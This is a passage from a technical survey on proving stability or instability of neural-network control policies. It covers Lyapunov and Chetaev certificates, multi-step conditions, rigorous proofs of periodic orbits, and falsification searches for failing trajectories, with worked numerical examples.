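The method works on the cubic system above with extra higher-order terms, where α,β-CROWN verified a certificate in 53 seconds and dReal, a solver for formulas with nonlinear functions, took 346 seconds. For a system with ten state variables, neither verifier could formally prove the candidate valid, and Liu only tested about a million random states. Roughly half lay in the candidate's sublevel set, and the function decreased at all of those.

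The verifier may also reject a valid function near the goal. Suppose the loop is $\dot{x} = Ax + h(x)$, where $h$ contains the nonlinear terms, and the candidate is a quadratic $x^\top P x$ that works for the linear part. The verifier must then show that $2x^\top P h(x) \le r|x|^2$ for some positive constant $r$. Liu and colleagues found that dReal could return false violations at the goal because both sides are zero there. They prove a stronger inequality instead, $2\|P\,Dh(x)\| \le r$, where $Dh$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$. At the goal, the left side is zero and the right side is $r$, so rounding errors no longer matter. For an inverted pendulum with a linear controller, dReal proved within a millisecond that this inequality holds for all states.

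None of these theorems for neural networks gives the number of units a Lyapunov network needs for a given policy. Liu and Fitzsimmons cite a similar result for polynomials, that the number of state variables and the degree of the equations don't set an upper limit on the degree a Lyapunov function may need. If a search with 64 units fails, a network with 65 might still work.

### A test that demands too much

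The discounted controller from the first section shows how a test can fail although the right function is already in its family. The plant is $x^+ = 2x + u$, and the policy minimises the sum of $\gamma^k(x_k^2 + u_k^2)$ over all steps $k$. The lowest possible cost from state $x$ has the form $J(x) = px^2$. Separating the first step from the rest gives

$$px^2 = \min_u \big[\,x^2 + u^2 + \gamma p\,(2x+u)^2\,\big].$$

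The best action is $u = -\frac{2\gamma p}{1+\gamma p}x$, so the closed loop is $x^+ = \frac{2}{1+\gamma p}x$. Substituting the action back gives $p = 1 + \frac{4\gamma p}{1+\gamma p}$. The loop is stable exactly when $\gamma p > 1$. At the boundary, $\gamma p = 1$, so $p = 3$ and $\gamma = 1/3$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, $p$ is about 3.56 and the policy is $u \approx -1.28x$, which gives the loop $x^+ = 0.72x$ from the first section.

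$J$ is a positive multiple of $x^2$, so it is a Lyapunov function whenever the loop is stable. With $\gamma = 0.5$, $J$ falls by about $1.72x^2$ per step.

The standard matrix test, which Long and colleagues take from 2017 work by Romain Postoyan and others, searches for a function made of $J$ plus a quadratic correction. It fails below 0.809 because of how it proves the decrease. If $\ell$ is the cost of the current step, then

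$$J(x^+) - J(x) = -\frac{\ell}{\gamma} + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}J(x).$$

The second term is positive because of the discount, so $J$ falls only if the first term outweighs it. The test replaces both terms with cautious estimates. It uses the undiscounted cost, $4.24x^2$, in place of $J(x)$, and $-\ell$ in place of $-\ell/\gamma$. The test must hold for every possible action, not only the one the policy takes, and an action of zero adds no cost, so the only bound available is $\ell \ge x^2$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, these estimates allow $J$ to rise by up to $3.24x^2$, although it actually falls by $1.72x^2$. The estimate is negative only when $4.24(1-\gamma) < \gamma$, which gives the threshold of 0.809. The correction term does not improve the threshold in this example.

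### Functions that may rise for a few steps

Another way to make the search easier is to relax the decrease condition. A *generalized* or multi-step Lyapunov function is a continuous function that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and for which some number of steps $M$ and some non-negative weights $\sigma_1(x), \dots, \sigma_M(x)$ satisfy

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i(x)\,V(x_i) < V(x), \qquad \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i(x) \ge 1,$$

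at every state except the goal. Here $x_i$ is the state $i$ steps after $x$. With $M = 1$ this is the ordinary decrease condition. With a larger $M$, the function may rise at some steps as long as the weighted average over the next $M$ steps is lower than its current value.

If $V$ were at least $V(x)$ at all of the next $M$ states, the weighted average would be too, because the weights average at least 1. So $V$ is lower than $V(x)$ at one or more of those states. Repeating the argument from such a state gives a sequence of states along which $V$ always falls. For a continuous loop on a bounded region, the largest drop available within $M$ steps has a positive minimum away from the goal, so $V$ tends to zero along the sequence, as in Lyapunov's theorem. Consecutive states in the sequence are at most $M$ steps apart, so by continuity the states in between also converge to the goal.

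The goal is also stable, by the two-ball argument from the first section. Here we choose the inner ball small enough that a trajectory starting in it cannot leave the outer ball within $M$ steps.

In the two-variable loop from the section on failed searches, for example, the squared length of the state can rise at first, but after five steps every state is closer to the goal than it started. The squared length is therefore a multi-step function with $M = 5$ and all the weight on the fifth step.

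Multi-step functions do not certify any continuous loop that lacks an ordinary Lyapunov function. They prove asymptotic stability, and the converse theorem then guarantees an ordinary one. If the weights are constant, there is even a formula for it. For $M = 2$ it is

$$W(x) = V(x) + \frac{\sigma_2}{2}V(g(x)),$$

because $W(g(x)) - W(x)$ equals $\frac{\sigma_1}{2}V(x_1) + \frac{\sigma_2}{2}V(x_2) - V(x)$, which is negative by assumption. But $W$ contains a copy of the whole closed loop, including the policy network, so a small family is unlikely to contain it. The multi-step condition lets the search look for the simpler $V$. In return, the verifier has to follow the loop for $M$ steps instead of one.

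Long and colleagues also derive a multi-step version of the matrix test. For the scalar plant, they report that using two steps, with weights 1.54 and 0.46, lowers the threshold for $\gamma$ from 0.809 to 0.623, and that longer horizons bring it closer to the true value of 1/3. These thresholds may be unreliable because the printed matrix conditions are too loose. With all the weight on the second step, those conditions hold even at $\gamma = 0.3$, where the loop diverges. The proof that multi-step functions imply stability does not depend on these conditions.

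### Multi-step certificates for trained policies

Long and colleagues then applied the idea to neural policies that they had trained by reinforcement learning and kept fixed. The tasks were the pendulum swing-up with weak torque from the first section and a cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. They used three common algorithms: PPO and SAC, which train a policy network directly, and TD-MPC, which plans ahead using a learned model.

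Reinforcement learning usually also trains a value network, which estimates the future reward or cost from each state. They built the candidate from this network $J$ and a new network $\varphi$:

$$V(x) = |J(x) - J(0)| + |\varphi(x) - \varphi(0)| + 0.01\,|x|^2.$$

The last term keeps $V$ positive away from the goal. A second new network computed the weights $\sigma_i$ for each state. Both new networks were trained on simulated trajectories, with a penalty wherever the weighted average exceeded 98% of the current value. Training took about 40 minutes for the pendulum and four hours for the cartpole on a single workstation.

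| Task | Policies | Steps $M$ | Random test states | Condition held | Excluded ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC | 15 | 10,000 | 100% | radius 0.05 |
| Cartpole | SAC, TD-MPC | 20 | 1,000,000 | 100% | radius 0.5 |

The PPO policy for the cartpole is missing from the table. It failed to stabilise the system from some starting states, so no function of either kind could have certified it on the whole state space.

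These results are checks at sampled states, not proofs, and the condition could fail between the samples. For the pendulum, it almost certainly does if the policy is continuous in the physical angle, because by Bhat and Bernstein's argument no such policy can bring the pendulum upright from every starting state. The set of states where the condition fails can be so thin that 10,000 random samples miss it.

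Another limitation is that Long and colleagues excluded a ball around the goal, because trained policies often settle near the goal rather than exactly at it. For the pendulum, the ball's radius of 0.05 corresponds to a tilt of about 3°. For the cartpole, the radius of 0.5 includes a motionless pole tilted by about 29°, so even a complete proof outside that ball would not show that the policy balances the pole upright.

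The experiments also don't show how much the extra steps helped. Long and colleagues report results for these fixed policies only with 15 and 20 steps, so an ordinary one-step search might have succeeded on some of them. They have no rule for choosing $M$ in advance.

They did compare different numbers of steps in a separate experiment, in which they trained the policy and $V$ together and then verified the result formally with α,β-CROWN. They used fixed weights there, because verifying a network that chooses the weights was too hard. The table shows the volume of the certified set:

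| System | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Path tracking | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
| Planar quadrotor | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

The volume for the pendulum more than doubled, from about 7% to about 16% of the box of states that the verifier checked. The other two systems gained about 10%. Verification took longer with more steps.

Long and colleagues retrained the policy for each number of steps, so each column describes a different controller. Some of the gain may come from controllers with larger regions of attraction, rather than from certificates that cover more of the same region. This pendulum is also easier to control than the one in the swing-up task. Its motor can deliver a torque of 6, while gravity exerts at most 0.74, so the motor can lift the pendulum directly from any angle. Measuring how much a multi-step condition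 helps with a given policy would require verifying the same policy with one, two and three steps.

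## How can a policy be proved unstable?

A Lyapunov search must fail if the goal is unstable, or if it is stable but some state in the searched region never reaches it. The two cases need different proofs and remedies. If the goal is unstable, shrinking the region doesn't help, because some states arbitrarily close to the goal move away from it. If only distant states fail to reach the goal, the policy may be fine and the region too large.

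### One plant, two policies

A plant with one state variable shows both cases. It grows by 20% per step without control, and the motor can push by at most 1:

$$x^+ = 1.2x + u, \qquad -1 \le u \le 1.$$

The policy $u = -0.7x$, clipped to the motor's limits, gives the closed loop $x^+ = 0.5x$ for $|x|$ up to about 1.43, where the clip has no effect. For larger positive $x$, the closed loop is $x^+ = 1.2x - 1$, which is positive and smaller than $x$ as long as $x < 5$. The same holds for negative $x$ by symmetry. So $x^2$ decreases from every nonzero state in $(-5, 5)$, and it certifies every interval around the goal that lies inside $(-5, 5)$.

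At $x = 5$ the full push only cancels the growth, since $1.2 \times 5 - 1 = 5$. Beyond 5, even with the full push, the excess over 5 grows by 20% per step, so a run from 5.01 passes 6 after 26 steps. Any search on a region that includes 5 must therefore fail, whatever family of functions it uses. Every allowed action gives $x^+ \ge 1.2x - 1$, so no policy can bring the state back from 5 or beyond, and retraining would not help.

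Now take $u = -2.5x$, clipped in the same way. For $|x| \le 0.4$ the loop is $x^+ = -1.3x$, so the policy overcorrects and each step lands 30% further from the goal, on the other side. The goal is therefore unstable. For example, a run from 0.001 is more than 0.4 away after 23 steps.

The state doesn't diverge, though. The largest overshoot comes from $x = 0.4$, which moves to $-0.52$, and the interval $[-0.52, 0.52]$ maps into itself. Every run that starts in this interval, except at the goal, ends up jumping from one side of the goal to the other, at a distance between 0.376 and 0.52 from it. Runs from further out, up to 5, nearly all end the same way. The exceptions start at $5 - 5/1.2^k$ for $k = 1, 2, \dots$ (0.83, 1.53, 2.11 and so on) or at the negatives of these states, and land exactly on the goal, but a random start will practically never be one of them.

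### Eigenvalues at the goal

The quickest test of the goal itself is linearisation. Near the goal a smooth closed loop is almost linear, $x^+ = Ax$ plus terms that are small compared with $|x|$, where $A$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$ at the goal:

$$A = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x}.$$

Bof and colleagues prove that the goal is asymptotically stable if every eigenvalue of $A$ has magnitude below 1, and unstable if any has magnitude above 1. The lecture notes *Geometrical theory of dynamical systems* give the continuous-time condition for instability, which is that an eigenvalue has positive real part. For the two policies above, $A$ is $1.2 - 0.7 = 0.5$ and $1.2 - 2.5 = -1.3$.

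The test needs only one differentiation of the network, so it makes sense to run it before any search. It is inconclusive when the largest eigenvalue magnitude is exactly 1. For example, $x^+ = x - x^3$ and $x^+ = x + x^3$ both have $A = 1$, but the goal is stable in the first and unstable in the second. A computed magnitude very close to 1 is also inconclusive, because rounding may have moved it from one side of 1 to the other.

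ReLU policies have a more serious problem when the goal lies on a boundary between linear pieces, because $g$ has no single derivative there. This is not rare. An easy way to make a ReLU network output zero at the origin is to leave out its constant terms, which also makes all the boundaries meet there.

Applying the eigenvalue test separately on each side of the goal can make a stable goal look unstable or an unstable one look stable. Suppose a loop is $x^+ = -2x$ on the right of the goal and $x^+ = -0.4x$ on the left. The state changes sides at every step, so two steps multiply it by 0.8. The goal is asymptotically stable although one side has an eigenvalue of magnitude 2.

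In two dimensions the opposite can happen. Take a plant with a policy made of a single ReLU unit:

$$x_1^+ = -0.5x_1 + x_2 + u, \qquad x_2^+ = -0.9x_1, \qquad u = -1.3\max(0, x_1).$$

On both sides of the line $x_1 = 0$, the eigenvalues have magnitude $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$, so each piece would be stable by itself. But the state $(1,0)$ moves to $(-1.8, -0.9)$, then $(0, 1.62)$, then $(1.62, 0)$, so three steps multiply it by 1.62. Scaling the starting state scales the whole run by the same factor, so a run from $(0.001, 0)$ grows just as fast, and the goal is unstable.

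Simpson (2016), in *The stability of fixed points on switching manifolds of piecewise-smooth continuous maps*, studies such corners in general. In one example, the two pieces multiply areas by 1.4 and 1.2, so neither would be stable alone, but the corner point is still asymptotically stable. This is possible because the map folds the plane, and the images of the two halves overlap. In another example, almost every run converges, with the distance to the goal shrinking by about 6% per step on average. But along a cycle of three directions, that distance grows by about 9% every three steps. The goal is therefore unstable, even though runs from random starts would all converge.

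When a single straight boundary through the goal separates two pieces, a real eigenvalue $\lambda > 1$ in either piece is still enough to prove instability. Its eigenvector or the opposite vector points into that piece, and a state on that ray moves directly away from the goal, with its distance multiplied by $\lambda$ at every step. With more pieces, this works only if one of those two vectors lies in the piece that has the eigenvalue.

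The piecewise-linear loop is exact near the goal for a linear plant with a ReLU policy, but only approximate for a nonlinear plant. Simpson proves that if every trajectory of the approximation converges, the goal of the real loop is exponentially stable. In the same paper, Simpson only conjectures that instability also carries over.

### Chetaev functions

Nikolai Chetaev's theorem works without derivatives, and it is to instability what Lyapunov's theorem is to stability. In the discrete-time form that Bof and colleagues prove, it asks for a continuous function $V$ with $V(0) = 0$ and a ball around the goal such that:

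- $V$ is positive at some states arbitrarily close to the goal.
- $V(g(x)) > V(x)$ at every state $x$ in the ball where $V(x) > 0$.

Then the goal is unstable. To prove this, we use the fact that a trajectory can start as close to the goal as we like at a state where $V$ has some value $a > 0$. While the trajectory stays in the ball, $V$ keeps rising, so it stays at or above $a$. By the same argument as in the proof of Lyapunov's theorem, $V$ then rises by at least some fixed $d > 0$ at each step. But $V$ is bounded on the ball, so the trajectory must eventually leave. The size of the ball doesn't depend on how close to the goal the trajectory starts.

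The function $x^2$ proves that the policy $u = -2.5x$ is unstable, because the function rises at every nonzero state less than 0.45 from the goal. The same function proved the gentler policy stable.

Chetaev's theorem improves on Lyapunov's own instability theorems by allowing $V$ to be positive on only part of the neighbourhood. The one-way joint from the section on policies that never diverge, $\dot\theta = 1 - \cos\theta$, requires this version. Trajectories that start just below the goal converge to it, so no function that is positive all round the goal can increase along every trajectory. Linearisation is also inconclusive, because the derivative of $1 - \cos\theta$ is zero at the goal. But $V = \theta$ is positive just past the goal and increases there, which proves that the goal is unstable.

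So the failed Lyapunov candidate for this joint, $-\theta$, proves instability when its sign is reversed. More generally, any continuous $V$ with $V(0)=0$ that decreases at every state near the goal except the goal itself determines whether the policy is stable there. If $V$ is positive on some small ball around the goal, except at the goal, it is a Lyapunov function and the policy is stable. Otherwise there are states arbitrarily close to the goal with $V \le 0$, and one step later $V$ is negative, so $-V$ is a Chetaev function and the policy is unstable.

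For linear loops, the equation $A^\top P A - P = -I$ usually supplies such a function. If $x_1^+ = 0.5x_1$ and $x_2^+ = 1.2x_2$, the solution gives $V = 1.33x_1^2 - 2.27x_2^2$, which falls by $|x|^2$ at every step and is negative along the $x_2$ axis, where the state grows. Bof and colleagues use this method to prove the instability half of the eigenvalue test. Close enough to the goal, the nonlinear terms are too small to invalidate the argument. *On the construction of Lyapunov functions with computer assistance* (2016) gives a sharper statement for continuous time. If no eigenvalue at the goal has zero real part, any quadratic that falls along all nearby trajectories has exactly as many negative eigenvalues as the loop has growing directions.

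Most searches can't prove instability this way because they consider only positive definite functions. The cutting-plane learner of Chen and colleagues, for example, searches only over positive definite matrices, so when it finds that no quadratic works, it may have excluded one that proves instability. Dropping the positivity constraint in a small region around the goal takes little extra work, and any function the search then finds there proves either stability or instability.

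The candidate can also be a neural network. *Chetaev Instability Framework for Kinetostatic Compliance-Based Protein Unfolding* (2022) states Chetaev's theorem for locally Lipschitz functions, which include ReLU networks. Verification is harder than for a Lyapunov function in one respect, because instability concerns starting points arbitrarily close to the goal, inside the small ball that verifiers usually leave out. Proving instability there requires eigenvalues or a quadratic function.

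### An unstable goal always has a Chetaev function

Like Lyapunov's theorem, Chetaev's has a converse. In continuous time, if the goal is unstable, a Chetaev function exists, and one can choose it to be positive at exactly those states from which the trajectory leaves a given bounded region. According to Kellett, Nikolai Krasovskii proved the first converse results. Krasovskii and Vrkoč (1955, *On the inverse theorem of Četaev*) then independently proved the general version given here.

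In discrete time a short construction works for any continuous loop that is defined everywhere. Because the goal is unstable, there is a radius $r$ such that trajectories from arbitrarily close starts get further away than $r$. Let $h(x) = \min(1, \max(0, |x| - r))$, which is zero inside the ball of radius $r$ and positive outside it, and define

$$V(x) = \max_{k \ge 0}\; 2^{-k}\, h(\phi(k,x)),$$

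where $\phi(k,x)$ is again the state $k$ steps after $x$. The value is positive exactly when the trajectory from $x$ leaves the ball at some point, and it is smaller the longer that takes. Inside the ball the term for $k = 0$ is zero, so moving one step along the trajectory just removes one factor of $\tfrac12$ from every other term, and $V(g(x)) = 2V(x)$. $V$ is also continuous, because all terms from step $k$ onwards are at most $2^{-k}$.

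For a continuous loop, an asymptotically stable goal has a Lyapunov function and an unstable goal has a Chetaev function. No goal has both, and some have neither, such as the origin of $x^+ = -x$, which is stable but doesn't attract nearby states. A failed search for a Chetaev function is no better evidence of stability than a failed search for a Lyapunov function is of instability. Only finding one of the two functions shows whether the goal is stable.

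### States that never reach the goal

A single trajectory, or a set of states that excludes the goal and that trajectories can't leave, can prove that some state in the region never reaches the goal. The goal itself may still be stable.

The simplest proof is to find a second equilibrium. Yarbrough and colleagues and *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) both require the origin to be the only equilibrium in the region, so it is worth looking for another before using their certification methods. With a linear plant $x^+ = Ax + Bu$ and a ReLU policy, the search is exact. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) gives the closed loop for such policies, which is $x^+ = (A + BH)x + Bb$ wherever the network equals $Hx + b$. An equilibrium in that piece must solve $x = (A+BH)x + Bb$, and the solution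 counts only if it lies in the piece. In the clipped example with $u=-0.7x$, the outer piece gives $x = 1.2x - 1$, so $x = 5$.

Periodic orbits work the same way over several steps. With $u = -2.5x$, the states $5/11$ and $-5/11$ map to each other. Two steps multiply a small deviation from this orbit by $1.2^2 = 1.44$, so the orbit repels nearby states and a simulation would never settle on it. It still proves that some states never reach the goal. In general, this multiplier is the product of the derivative matrices along the orbit. If all its eigenvalues have magnitude below 1, the orbit attracts a whole neighbourhood of starting states, which is a much more serious problem for an engineer.

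An invariant set that excludes the goal proves failure from many starting states at once and doesn't require a repeating trajectory. With $u = -2.5x$, consider all states with $0.36 \le |x| \le 0.525$. After one step, $|x|$ lies between 0.37 and 0.52, so the state is still in the set. This one-step check proves that no run from the set ever gets within 0.36 of the goal, even with a disturbance of up to 0.005 per step. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) uses interval analysis to certify that boxes and slanted boxes are invariant for loops with neural controllers. Such tools are normally used to show that a system stays somewhere safe, but a box that excludes the goal shows that the policy fails.

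Bof and colleagues show that the states a bounded trajectory keeps returning to, or arbitrarily close to, form a closed invariant set. If the goal is asymptotically stable and the trajectory doesn't converge to it, this set can't contain the goal, because the trajectory would then enter the region of attraction and converge. The set may have a complicated shape, though, and a box around it may not be invariant.

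### From a simulated orbit to a proof

A simulated run that repeats does not prove that the real loop has a periodic orbit. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so every bounded run of a fixed loop eventually repeats exactly. Interval arithmetic makes a proof possible. It replaces each number with an interval and rounds the ends outwards, so the result always contains the true value.

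Alonso Mozo, Hénot and Lappicy (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Rigorously Locate Periodic Orbits in Discrete Dynamics*, describe the method in three steps:

1. Write the orbit as a system of equations. An orbit of $p$ states is a zero of $F(x_0,\dots,x_{p-1}) = \big(g(x_{p-1}) - x_0,\; g(x_0) - x_1,\; \dots,\; g(x_{p-2}) - x_{p-1}\big)$.
2. Compute an approximate zero $\bar{x}$ with Newton's method, and a matrix $M$ that approximately inverts the derivative $DF(\bar{x})$.
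3. Use interval arithmetic to prove that the map $x \mapsto x - MF(x)$ is a contraction near $\bar{x}$, which means that it brings points closer together. A contraction that maps a ball into itself has exactly one fixed point there, and this point is a true zero of $F$.

The third step needs three bounds. $Y$ bounds the size of $MF(\bar{x})$, $Z_1$ bounds the error of $M$ as an inverse, and $Z_2$ bounds how fast $M\,DF$ changes near $\bar{x}$. If some radius $r$ satisfies

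$$Y + r(Z_1 - 1) + \tfrac12 r^2 Z_2 \le 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad Z_1 + rZ_2 < 1,$$

then exactly one true zero lies within $r$ of $\bar{x}$.

The worked example starts from the rough guess that 0.51 and 0.79 form an orbit of period two for the map $x^+ = 3.2x(1-x)$. Interval arithmetic gives $Y \approx 0.0128$, $Z_2 \approx 20.7$ and a negligible $Z_1$, and $r = 2^{-6} \approx 0.0156$ satisfies both conditions. The intervals of that radius around 0.51 and 0.79 don't overlap, so the true orbit has two different states. A guess with more digits reduces the error to about $10^{-12}$. With $p = 1$, the same procedure proves that a second equilibrium exists.

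A related test can also rule orbits out. *Efficient method for detection of periodic orbits in chaotic maps and flows* (2007) applies an interval version of Newton's method to a whole box. If the image lies inside the box, the box contains exactly one orbit of the chosen period. If the image doesn't overlap the box, the box contains no such orbit. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, and one tries a box of a different size. The contraction test also needs the closed loop to be continuously differentiable near the orbit, so for a ReLU policy the states of the orbit must lie away from the corners.

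In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) applied this kind of proof to reinforcement-learning controllers for pendulum swing-up and cartpole swing-up. Some controllers were deep networks, and others were short formulas that imitate such networks. They proved that periodic orbits away from the goal exist for the controllers below. Step sizes are in seconds. The simulations use either explicit Euler or semi-implicit Euler, which updates the velocities first and then uses them to update the positions.

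| Controller | Task | Explicit Euler | Semi-implicit Euler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula published by other researchers | Pendulum | 0.05, 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025, 0.001 | 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025, 0.001 |
| Formula tuned by gradient descent | Pendulum | 0.025, 0.0125 | 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 |
| Formula tuned by evolutionary search | Pendulum | 0.05, 0.0125 | none stated |
| Deep network | Cartpole | 0.01, about 0.005 | 0.01, about 0.005 |

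The pendulum controllers were trained in simulation using the semi-implicit method with a step of 0.05. The published formula has no proved orbit in that setting, and all 100 simulated runs reached the upright position. Under explicit Euler with the same step, the formula's average return fell from $-150$ to $-703$, where 0 is perfect. The simulator is the plant here, so each proof holds only for the method and step size it uses. But this formula has orbits under both methods down to a step of 0.001, so a pendulum in continuous time likely has one too, though the theorem doesn't cover that case.

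The deep network for the cartpole has two hidden layers, with 400 and 300 units, and its orbits occur in the setting it trained on. Cyranka and colleagues believe this is the first such proof for a deep neural controller. The orbits are small, but at every step the cart's speed, the pole's angle or the pole's angular velocity is at least 0.036, which for the angle means about two degrees. So the cartpole provably never comes fully to rest from states on these orbits, though an engineer might well accept the wobble. The theorem doesn't prove that the upright state is unstable, because the orbits stay at least a fixed distance from it.

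Each equation for a periodic orbit involves only one step of the loop, so the intervals grow much less than they do when the whole loop is simulated in interval arithmetic. In a simulation, each step widens the intervals, and the widening compounds. One pendulum run of 1,000 steps needed 163 bits of precision, about three times the usual 53. For the deep cartpole network, the intervals grew too fast to prove anything about the total penalty over a long run.

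## How are failing trajectories searched for, and what does finding none show?

A proof that some state never reaches the goal usually starts from a simulated run that appears to fail. Researchers call the search for such runs falsification. Many also use the word for the step in most neural Lyapunov methods that searches for a state where a candidate function violates its conditions. Finding such a state refutes the candidate, whereas a failing run is evidence against the policy.

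### Searching for a violating state

To test a candidate $V$, the loop only has to take one step. The search looks for the state where $V(g(x)) - V(x)$ is largest, and it can follow the gradient, because software can differentiate through the policy, the plant and $V$ together. The standard method is projected gradient descent:

1. Draw a batch of random states in the region.
2. Move each state a short way in the direction that raises $V(g(x)) - V(x)$.
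3. If a state leaves the region, move it back to the nearest point inside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then keep the states where $V$ fails to fall.

Suppose this method is applied to the policy $u = -0.7x$ from the last section, whose runs converge only from inside $(-5, 5)$, with $V = x^2$ and the region $[-5.05, 5.05]$. $V$ fails to decrease only where $|x| \ge 5$, which is 1% of the region. A climb that starts where $|x| > 2.73$ ends at the edge of the region and finds a violation. A climb that starts closer in ends at the goal, where the change in $V$ is zero. So 46% of random starts succeed, and five climbs find a violation with 95% probability. Plain random sampling needs about 300 states to reach the same probability.

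*Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Clark and colleagues, 2023) trained a policy and $V$ together, using gradient search to find most violations and an exact solver only after a round of training ended. On a pendulum, this took 8 seconds on average and succeeded every time. When the exact solver had to find all the violations, training took more than 300 seconds and succeeded 80% of the time. On a path-following task, the method with gradient search took 10 to 14 seconds, while the solver-only method took more than 550 and succeeded only 10% of the time. The exact solver is still needed for the final proof, because a gradient search that finds nothing may have stopped at a local optimum and missed a violation.

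The meaning of a violation also depends on the condition. Yang and colleagues trained a controller for a planar quadrotor with six state variables. Gradient search always found violations when they required $V$ to fall on the whole box of states, the stricter condition from the section on failed searches. When they required it only inside the sublevel set, they obtained a controller and a function that α,β-CROWN verified in 1.1 hours.

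### Scoring a whole run

Searching for a failing run means choosing a starting state, simulating the loop from it and checking whether the run meets a requirement. An optimiser cannot use a yes-or-no verdict to tell which passing runs came closer to failing, so most tools compute a score that measures this. They take a requirement written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a car whose speed must never exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. The score, called robustness, is 120 minus the top speed in that time. A run that peaks at 119.6 passes by 0.4, and one that peaks at 120.2 fails by 0.2.

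In general, "always" takes the smallest margin over a period and "eventually" takes the largest. For a controller, the natural requirement is that the state gets within $\varepsilon$ of the goal by some deadline $T_1$ and then stays there for a time $T_2$:

$$\rho = \max_{0 \le t \le T_1}\; \min_{t \le s \le t + T_2} \big(\varepsilon - |x(s)|\big).$$

For each possible arrival time $t$, the inner minimum is the worst margin over the following $T_2$. The outer maximum is the largest of these worst margins. If $\rho$ is negative, the run never stayed close for long enough.

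A practical weakness of this score is that all runs that converge comfortably get nearly the same value. The table shows this for the policy $u = -0.7x$ with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $T_2 = 10$ steps.

| Starting state | Score with deadline 20 | Score with deadline 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1000 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.1000 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.0998 | −2.41 |
| 4.99 | −4.52 | −4.88 |
| 5.01 | −4.96 | −4.96 |

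An optimiser that starts between 2 and 4 has no direction to search in under the generous deadline, because the scores there are flat. The strict deadline produces scores that slope steadily towards the failing states beyond 5, but the scores at 3 and 4 are negative even though those runs converge. It therefore makes sense to search with a strict deadline and judge the results with a generous one.

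The distance $|x|$ also mixes quantities with different units. In a cartpole, a large but harmless cart position can hide a persistent error in the pole's angle. Dividing each variable by its own tolerance before computing the distance largely solves this for a simple goal. The requirement also misses goals that attract every run without being stable, because those runs eventually settle. To catch them, the score must also limit how far a run that starts near the goal may stray.

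### Choosing the next start

Random sampling draws each start independently, without using the scores. It needs no gradients or tuning, and it is the only one of these methods that gives a simple statistical guarantee when it finds no failures.

If the simulator is differentiable, the search can follow gradients here too. By the chain rule, the effect of the start on the state $T$ steps later is a product of one-step derivatives:

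$$\frac{\partial x_T}{\partial x_0} = Dg(x_{T-1})\,\cdots\,Dg(x_1)\,Dg(x_0).$$

Over a long run this product tends to vanish or explode. In the scalar loop, a small change to the starting state is multiplied over 20 steps by 0.00003 if the start is 3, and by 38 if it is 4.99. Maximising the sum of squared distances from the equilibrium along the run works better. This sum consists of the first terms of the trajectory sum from the converse theorems, which is infinite for every starting state whose trajectory never converges. The slope of the finite sum at 3 is about 28, so the search moves outward easily.

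Without differentiable equations for the plant, the search can use a learned model instead. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) uses optimal control to look for failing trajectories of such a model. The plant may not fail where the model does, so the next step is to test any failure found on the real system.

Black-box optimisation uses only the robustness scores to guide the search. The best-known tools are S-TaLiRo and Breach. The user describes each start, and any input signal that changes over time, with a short list of numbers. The tool simulates one list, computes its score, chooses the next list from the scores so far, and stops when a score is negative. It can choose by simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse score to escape a local minimum, or by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model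 to the scores. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues let a large language model choose. Their prompt contains the requirement, the names of the signals, the outputs of the last ten runs, and when each run came closest to failing.

Adaptive stress testing uses a reinforcement-learning agent to search over small disturbances, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors, applied to the system at every step. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a cycle in which the agent picks a disturbance, and the simulator applies it, lets the controller act, and returns the disturbance's likelihood and whether a failure has occurred. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), when a run ends without a failure, the agent loses points in proportion to how far the run was from one. Likelier disturbances earn more points, so the agent learns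 to find the most probable way for the system to fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the method found several categories of near mid-air collisions in tests of a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and that the researchers passed these findings on to the ACAS X team.

A run that fails under disturbances may point to a failure of the fixed closed loop without them, but it doesn't prove one. A stable loop can also fail if the disturbances are strong enough. To check, one can simulate again from the last state of the failed run with the disturbances switched off. If the new run doesn't converge either, that state is a failing start for the undisturbed loop.

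### Violating states as starting points

There is a mathematical reason why the states that refute a candidate are good places to start simulations. Suppose that the closed loop is continuous, and that a run stays in a bounded region without ever getting close to the goal. The states that it keeps returning to form the closed invariant set described in the last section. Any continuous candidate $V$ has a smallest value on this set, at some state $y$. The state after $y$ is also in the set, so $V$ can't be lower there, which makes $y$ a violating state.

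Each candidate's violating states therefore include one on every attracting cycle in the region and on every other pattern of this kind. Simulating from a fine sample of the violating states, which may fill only a small part of the region, finds the attracting cycles and patterns. For the policy $u = -2.5x$ and $V = x^2$, the violating states are those within about 0.45 of the goal, and every run that starts from one of them, other than the goal itself, ends in the permanent wobble described earlier. Runs that start near a repelling cycle drift away from it, so finding the cycle takes Newton's method. $V$ can fall all the way along a run that leaves the region, so the search should also start from states whose next step lies outside the region.

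Many violating states do not lead to failing trajectories, as in the two-variable linear loop. A run that converges from such a state is still useful to the learner, because a valid $V$ must decrease at every state along it.

### Results on neural controllers

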